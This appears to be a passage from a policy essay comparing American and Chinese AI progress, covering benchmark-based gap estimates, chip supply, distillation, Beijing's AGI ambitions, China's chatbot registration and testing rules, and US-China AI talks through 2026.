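Toner gave her estimate in the September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave his at a Harvard forum, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Both estimates are informed judgements rather than calculations. CAISI ran a suite of benchmarks and compared the results with those of earlier American models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made a similar comparison using 70 narrow tests of hacking skills, which Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 465*.

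The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations into an index and compares models' scores on the same date. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (Qi, 2026) gives the index's scores for early December.

| Date | Source | Gap | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least 2 to 3 years | Opinions of Chinese researchers |
| September 2025 | Toner | 9 months or longer | Her judgement |
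| December 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023, range 4 to 14 | Release dates of models with matching scores |
| April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks |
| July 2026 | UK AISI, in Clark | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tests |
| October 2026 | Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | About 6 months | His judgement |
| October 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 12 points | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) and Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |
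| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in Qi | 18 points | Kimi K3.1 Pro (47) and Claude Fable 5.2 (65) |

The lag seemed to be vanishing in the summer of 2026. On 16 July the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It beat the best American models at building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described Silicon Valley as jolted. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had only narrowed, from six to nine months (a debated estimate) to perhaps three to five.

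Moonshot's own results were less one-sided than the headlines. scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks but beat Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, on only 12.

Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest American models at hacking. For *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and UK AISI tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that let an intruder run any code, while Kimi K3 failed on all 41. These were preliminary tests of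 one skill, and the institutes did not estimate the gap in months.

On 9 October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Less than three weeks later Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index, drawing 60 per cent of it from tests with private questions or answers. Closed models' lead over the best open-weight model, Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. (Moonshot had not yet published that model's weights.) Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so some of the earlier parity probably came from familiarity with public tests. But Artificial Analysis also changed the subjects tested, adding science tasks on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 63. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on one of the retained tests, which involves operating a computer by typed commands.

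Between late October and early December, the top American score rose by seven points and Kimi's by one. Both were measured on essentially the same index, so a change of test can't explain the difference. Qi, an AI entrepreneur, asks whether it reflects release schedules or something deeper, and suspects that American laboratories are starting to use AI to improve AI. Six weeks is too short to tell, especially since several American companies released models in that time.

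Moonshot's Chinese rivals are further back. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Beijing-based Zhipu's GLM-5.3 both scored 32 in October, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. V4.1 Flash had looked much stronger in September, when Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* that it narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Sol on an older public coding test.

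The 2026 estimates that convert test results into months put Chinese AI four to eight months behind American AI, and the autumn scores make the upper end more likely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months. The essay's "years, not months" no longer describes the gap. Critics of the race narrative therefore need the essay's other two claims more than they did in 2023, namely that Chinese laboratories lack chips and that they depend on American research.

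### Chips

Sullivan attributes the American lead largely to chips. He told the Harvard forum that China makes about 4 per cent as many as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 per cent. If so, roughly nine-tenths of the computing power available to Chinese developers comes from foreign chips.

When Scott Alexander estimated the effect of regulation, he assumed that America had ten times as much compute as China. Sullivan's figure of 40 per cent would make it two and a half times as much. At Alexander's rate of one to two years of lead for each tenfold difference, America would be five to ten months ahead, which is close to what the tests show. If China had only its own 4 per cent, the lead would be 17 to 34 months, about the lag that the essay described. This calculation is crude because it uses the number of chips as a measure of computing power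 and leaves out any ways around the shortage that Chinese engineers might find.

The Chinese company Moonshot says it raised its computing efficiency by 250 per cent while training Kimi K3 on limited hardware, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot also published a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, so American laboratories with more chips can use the same methods.

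Chinese chips are also becoming easier to use. In early December, DeepSeek published code for running models commercially on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TMTPost's *数智周报* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest. Running a model is easier than training one, though Huawei had already trained PanGu-α on Ascend chips in 2021. Making enough of these chips is harder for China than making them easier to use.

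A US rule from November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote access to American chips, which they could still rent legally when the 2023 essay appeared. The rule is too recent to have caused the gap to widen that autumn. If it works, its effects should appear in Chinese models in 2027.

### Who follows whom

R1 fits the essay's image of a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream because DeepSeek was following o1, although it did so faster than many American companies. Lambert considers Kimi K3 a different kind of achievement because Moonshot built it by scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and model design, and did not need a new American idea to copy.

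American officials say that Chinese companies copy more directly, through distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts say that distillation is not the only explanation for the companies' progress. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

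The Decoder, a technology news site, thinks Kimi K3's poor hacking results lend the accusation some support. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking, so a company that copied their answers would learn little about it. But a company that focused on other skills would get the same results.

If distillation matters as much as the officials say, it supports the 2023 essay and weakens the case for racing. Chinese companies can learn more from each stronger model that an American company sells, so faster American progress speeds up theirs too. Restricting access to the models would protect the lead better than speed would. It would also make Chinese laboratories less dependent on American models, since they would have to develop more methods of their own.

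Influence already runs in the other direction. In February 2024 DeepSeek published a training method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to each question, a checker scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. For an answer with score *r*, the strength of the push is

(*r* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

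An earlier method, widely used to train chatbots, needed a second large network to predict how well the model would do. DeepSeek's method uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and compute the second network would need. Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab in Seattle, have since trained models with it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little about their training for outsiders to know how much they have borrowed.

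The image of Chinese laboratories moving in America's slipstream is now only partly right. They still tend to reach each level of capability after American laboratories, and they gain from knowing what works. But they also invent methods, and nobody has shown that they would stop if the Americans did. That question may get a partial test, since TMTPost reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next generation of models on safety grounds.

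### Invention and diffusion

Ding thinks comparing the best models misses most of what matters. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving and finds uses in many industries, but its full benefits come only after those industries have made inventions of their own. Electricity raised productivity once manufacturers had rearranged their factories and designed appliances such as refrigerators. The country that gains most is therefore the one with the best diffusion, or spread of the technology through its economy, whoever invented it. Ding's main precedent is the period from 1870 to 1914. America did not dominate the great inventions in electricity and chemicals, but its manufacturers adopted machine tools in almost every branch of industry, and its economy outgrew those of Britain and Germany.

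By this standard he finds China weak. It ranked 83rd in an international index of access to digital technology, 67 places behind the United States. Much AI reaches businesses through cloud computing, which more than 85 per cent of American firms used in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. By 2020 fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun projects that use data to make predictions. China had less than half as many AI practitioners as America, and its companies and universities co-wrote fewer than half as many AI papers. Censorship makes it harder to offer chatbots to the public, and controls on data have kept small firms from using foreign cloud services.

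Most of these figures predate ChatGPT, and some of the others do not distinguish China from other countries. Ding cites a 2024 survey in which only 7 per cent of Americans used ChatGPT daily. The figures for cloud computing and skilled workers are the most useful, because they compare the two countries directly and measure things firms need before they can use AI.

Newer data look better for China. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier. Stanford's 2026 index shows China leading in robots, which Ding had listed among the technologies its firms were slow to adopt. Neither figure refutes him, because the user count includes people who only ask chatbots for recipes, and a country with so much manufacturing can lead in the number of robots even if most of its firms have none.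 Evidence that ordinary Chinese companies have changed how they work would be a stronger challenge to his argument.

Chinese models have spread widely abroad. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that they made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. No other country had a larger share, and by March developers had published more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. Downloads don't measure use, though, and they leave out the closed models that most American companies sell. The spread of Chinese models gives Chinese companies influence over the tools that foreign developers build on, and Colin Kahl treats competition for that influence as a distinct contest. But it doesn't narrow China's implementation gap, because by Ding's reasoning an American manufacturer that runs its factory better with an Alibaba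 model raises American productivity.

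## What China's government wants from AI and how it regulates it

Most of the AI goals China's government has published concern diffusion, which Ding thinks matters more than invention. The main exception is the oldest, a July 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, for Chinese AI to match the world's best by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Gregory and Hammond, in American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026), quote the plan's aim to "build China's first-mover advantage". Its use of the language of a race alarmed many Americans.

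Later plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued the "AI+" plan, which directs ministries and local governments to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, welfare, public administration and international cooperation. Its target is 70 per cent penetration for "smart terminal devices" and AI agents by 2027, and 90 per cent by 2030. AI-equipped phones and cars count as smart devices, so China could meet much of the target without many firms changing how they work. The plan does not mention AGI, but it does call for new model designs and very large computing clusters.

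The Five-Year Plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 briefly mentions AGI, promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the phrase is weak evidence of a new national goal. The same Chinese term appears once in the 2017 plan, in a passing mention of mathematical models. It can also mean general-purpose AI, as *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out, and the verb "explore" implies no deadline.

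### Is Beijing racing towards AGI?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Beijing is not rushing to build AGI, based on its actions as well as its documents. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) argues that a government in a hurry would import every advanced Nvidia chip it could get, take over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba, and stop laboratories from publishing their best models. In February 2026 Beijing was doing none of these things. It was limiting chip imports to protect Chinese chipmakers and promoting open-source AI. That April, Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as "a powerful, general-purpose technology" to improve other industries.

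Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies how Chinese AI rules are made, draws the same conclusion from how China directs its subsidies. In a 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, he said Beijing was telling local officials to subsidise applications that suited their areas, not to pool their computing power and give it to DeepSeek.

Gregory and Hammond describe how Beijing sets priorities and provinces and cities compete to meet them, because officials win promotion through visible results. Many cities give AI companies vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting compute, which spreads the available chips among many firms. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province, has specialised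 in data centres and has more than 50. Gregory and Hammond put their combined AI capacity at about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of what Elon Musk's xAI controls at one site in Memphis.

The sums are also modest by American standards. China's national AI investment fund started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and the Bank of China has announced another 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in financing. Chan told Congress that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

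The heads of China's leading laboratories do talk about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, says his company exists to find out what AGI is. Eddie Wu of Alibaba expects AI to go beyond AGI to a superintelligence capable of "iterative self-improvement", the process that Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts Beijing with Silicon Valley, but these companies differ much less from Silicon Valley than Beijing does. The Chinese companies have less compute than their American rivals, and Beijing has not pooled the country's supply for them.

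Matthew Johnson argues in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) that the state shares their ambition. He points to an institute for general AI that Beijing's city government and the science ministry have backed since 2020, and to similar programmes in Anhui and Shanghai. He also cites Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Chan replies that local governments use "general AI" and "AI" almost interchangeably. But Chan supports this with a 2023 *People's Daily* article that describes general AI as able to generalise "in a human-like way", which is close to what Americans mean by AGI.

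Johnson's best point is that diffusion and frontier research can support each other, so spending on factories does not prove that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. His claim that the AI+ plan made AGI a national goal is weaker, because it depends on treating the plan's targets for agents and large models as targets for AGI. Xi's remarks to the Politburo show that he wants China to lead in AI, but he did not say that the lead depends on reaching AGI first. Gregory and Hammond, whose position falls between Chan's and Johnson's, think Beijing is supporting several approaches and has not settled on one.

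China may also have a secret programme that its public documents don't reveal. Sheehan said of a possible hidden data centre in western China, "We cannot rule that out." But chips are scarce in China, and a government saving them for a secret project would be unlikely to tell every province to use them in hospitals and factories. The technology analyst Selina Xu added on the same podcast that American intelligence or Nvidia would notice smuggling on the necessary scale. Jake Sullivan's estimate of China's computing power implies that smuggling and remote access have been substantial, but it also shows that American officials know about them. The podcast's host, Tristan Harris, said that China had begun tracking the passports of DeepSeek's staff. That would fit a secret project, but also an ordinary fear of losing talent.

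The evidence that China is trying to lead in AI is stronger than the evidence that its government is rushing to build AGI. This weakens the claim that the US and Chinese governments are pursuing the same goal. It is less reassuring about the future, because Beijing could change its policy faster than outsiders could detect the change.

### A change of tone in 2026

Xi began to speak about AI more urgently in 2026. In January he told officials that China was on the cusp of an "epoch-making major technological revolution", according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026). On 8 July he warned scientists of an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets as an escalation. Later that month, speaking at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending in person for the first time, he said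 AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. She adds that he may not have meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. Sheehan (2026) explains in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that Chinese officials also use the phrase for the state's control over technology and for the control of industrial systems. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group explains the shift by saying that officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but no longer can.

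Xi's speech could point towards restraint or racing, because a leader who comes to believe in very powerful AI may want to slow it down or to have it first. Sheehan noticed that Xi introduced his conclusion with a proverb about wise men adapting to change, and took the proverb as a hint that current policy might not last.

One of the signs Chan said to watch for has since partly appeared. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the deployment of some models overseas, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that companies have already released as open source. In July, Chinese laboratory leaders had said the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Beijing seems to be giving itself the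 power to keep future models in China without yet abandoning open source.

### The rules of 2023

Toner, Xiao and Ding's claim that China regulated AI more tightly rested on rules that were only months old or still in draft. The first set took effect in January 2023 and covered "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Providers had to verify users' identities, label content that might mislead the public, and obtain consent before anyone edited a person's face or voice. The term came from industry. Officials had been discussing how to regulate deepfakes until Tencent, which had large investments in entertainment and games, began publishing reports about "deep synthesis", a name that emphasized the technology's benefits. Sheehan uses this example to show that companies and academics shape Chinese rules and that Xi does not dictate the details.

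In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI that were much stricter than the final measures. The final measures came out in July and took effect on 15 August.

| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more so |
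| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Correct the model, with no deadline |
| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public in mainland China is not offered the service |
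| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan where other laws set none | Mainly penalties under existing laws |

The regulator replaced guarantees that no developer could give with a duty to make an effort, but it kept the political requirements. Services must still uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or damages the country's image. Ding predicted this outcome in his *Asterisk* interview. It meant that the 2023 essay's strongest example of strict Chinese regulation was out of date within weeks of publication.

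### How registration and testing work

Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company tests it against a standard that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and the misuse of trade secrets. Testers put a sample of at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

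Two further tests measure refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted questions, some of which concern Chinese politics, history and culture. The second test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject, the crude solution that Toner, Xiao and Ding described in 2023.

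The company then submits its results, its list of blocked keywords and other documents to the regulator, whose approval works in practice like a licence. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 registered tools in April 2025, with 250 to 300 more added each month. The older register, for deep synthesis, held 3,234 of them, and the newer one, for generative AI services, held 505. The total includes face-swapping apps and customer-service bots, and some companies appear dozens of times. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three.

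Officials also supervise AI labs informally. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute traces this "quiet, behind-the-scenes" oversight to lessons Beijing drew from the fintech boom and the crackdown that followed.

China has added to the 2023 rules without passing a general AI law. Since September 2025 companies have had to mark AI-generated content with visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. In 2026 the regulator penalised the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). An amendment adding AI safety to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. In September the government issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of principles that now covers AI agents and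 open-source models.

### Speech, safety and speed

Most of China's binding AI rules govern the content AI presents to the public. They deal much less with the risk that a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its operators' control. Lu describes the requirements on the underlying models as "modest". Even China's first technical document on AI emergencies dealt mainly with content, according to Sheehan.

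Chinese companies voluntarily publish little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for 31, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine of the models had results published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies averaged nearly 100 releases each, so many were probably minor variants, and some models may have been tested without the results being published. Even so, outsiders have little basis for judging the safety of most Chinese models.

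This may change. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026. By November, officials were preparing standards covering AI from development to deployment, partly to stop it from escaping human control (AiSeek, *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment*, 2026). The reports gave no date. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing of models' capabilities before release. China's regulator already approves chatbots, so it could add such tests more easily than a regulator starting from nothing.

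American law has the opposite emphasis. The First Amendment would rule out most of China's political content requirements. But California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. A June 2026 executive order concerns access to models before their release, according to the notes for *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. No federal statute required outside testing of frontier models when Amodei proposed one that November.

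The essay's comparison therefore still holds for public chatbots, which companies need official approval to offer in China but not in America, though no longer for catastrophic risk, on which California requires more public disclosure than China does. Governments also affect developers in ways other than regulating software. Gregory and Hammond point out that America regulates software lightly but makes data centres and power lines slow to build, while China does roughly the reverse.

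China's rules delayed some AI products but did not stop Chinese models from catching up. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after the regulator had approved it, although early reviews suggest the chatbot needed the time anyway. DeepSeek's R1, released while the July measures were in force, cut the lag to the shortest in Epoch AI's record.

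Nobody knows how fast Chinese laboratories would have moved without the rules, and the shortage of chips probably slowed them more. China's record is still evidence against the claim that any serious regulation would make a country lose the race. It is much weaker evidence about the delays Amodei proposes. Chinese laboratories can train and test a model without registering it, so China's rules mostly delay the sale of a finished product, whereas Amodei's proposal would delay work on the next model.

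### Negotiation

Toner told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that the groundwork for official talks on AI was missing. The two governments had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no regular process followed. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts.

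A more regular process began in September 2026, when Washington announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents. Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

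Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a firmer commitment that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found in November that no written statement released after the talks contained that commitment. China's published wording commits it to little that is new. According to Sheehan, Chinese documents have used the same language on human control since 2021, and Xi had repeated it in Shanghai in July.

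People who want America to race can fairly say that Shenzhen produced no limit that either country could verify the other was following. Aschenbrenner's prediction that rivals would break any treaty remains untested because no treaty exists. Critics of the race narrative can answer that, a year after Toner found the groundwork missing, the two governments have a forum and a way to warn each other about accidents. An incident channel is useful even to governments that distrust each other, because neither gains from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. Lu thinks safety may be one of the few subjects on which American and Chinese interests overlap. The two countries could use the dialogue to test that by agreeing to both publish Bessent's version of the military commitment, as they did with a commitment on nuclear weapons in 2024.
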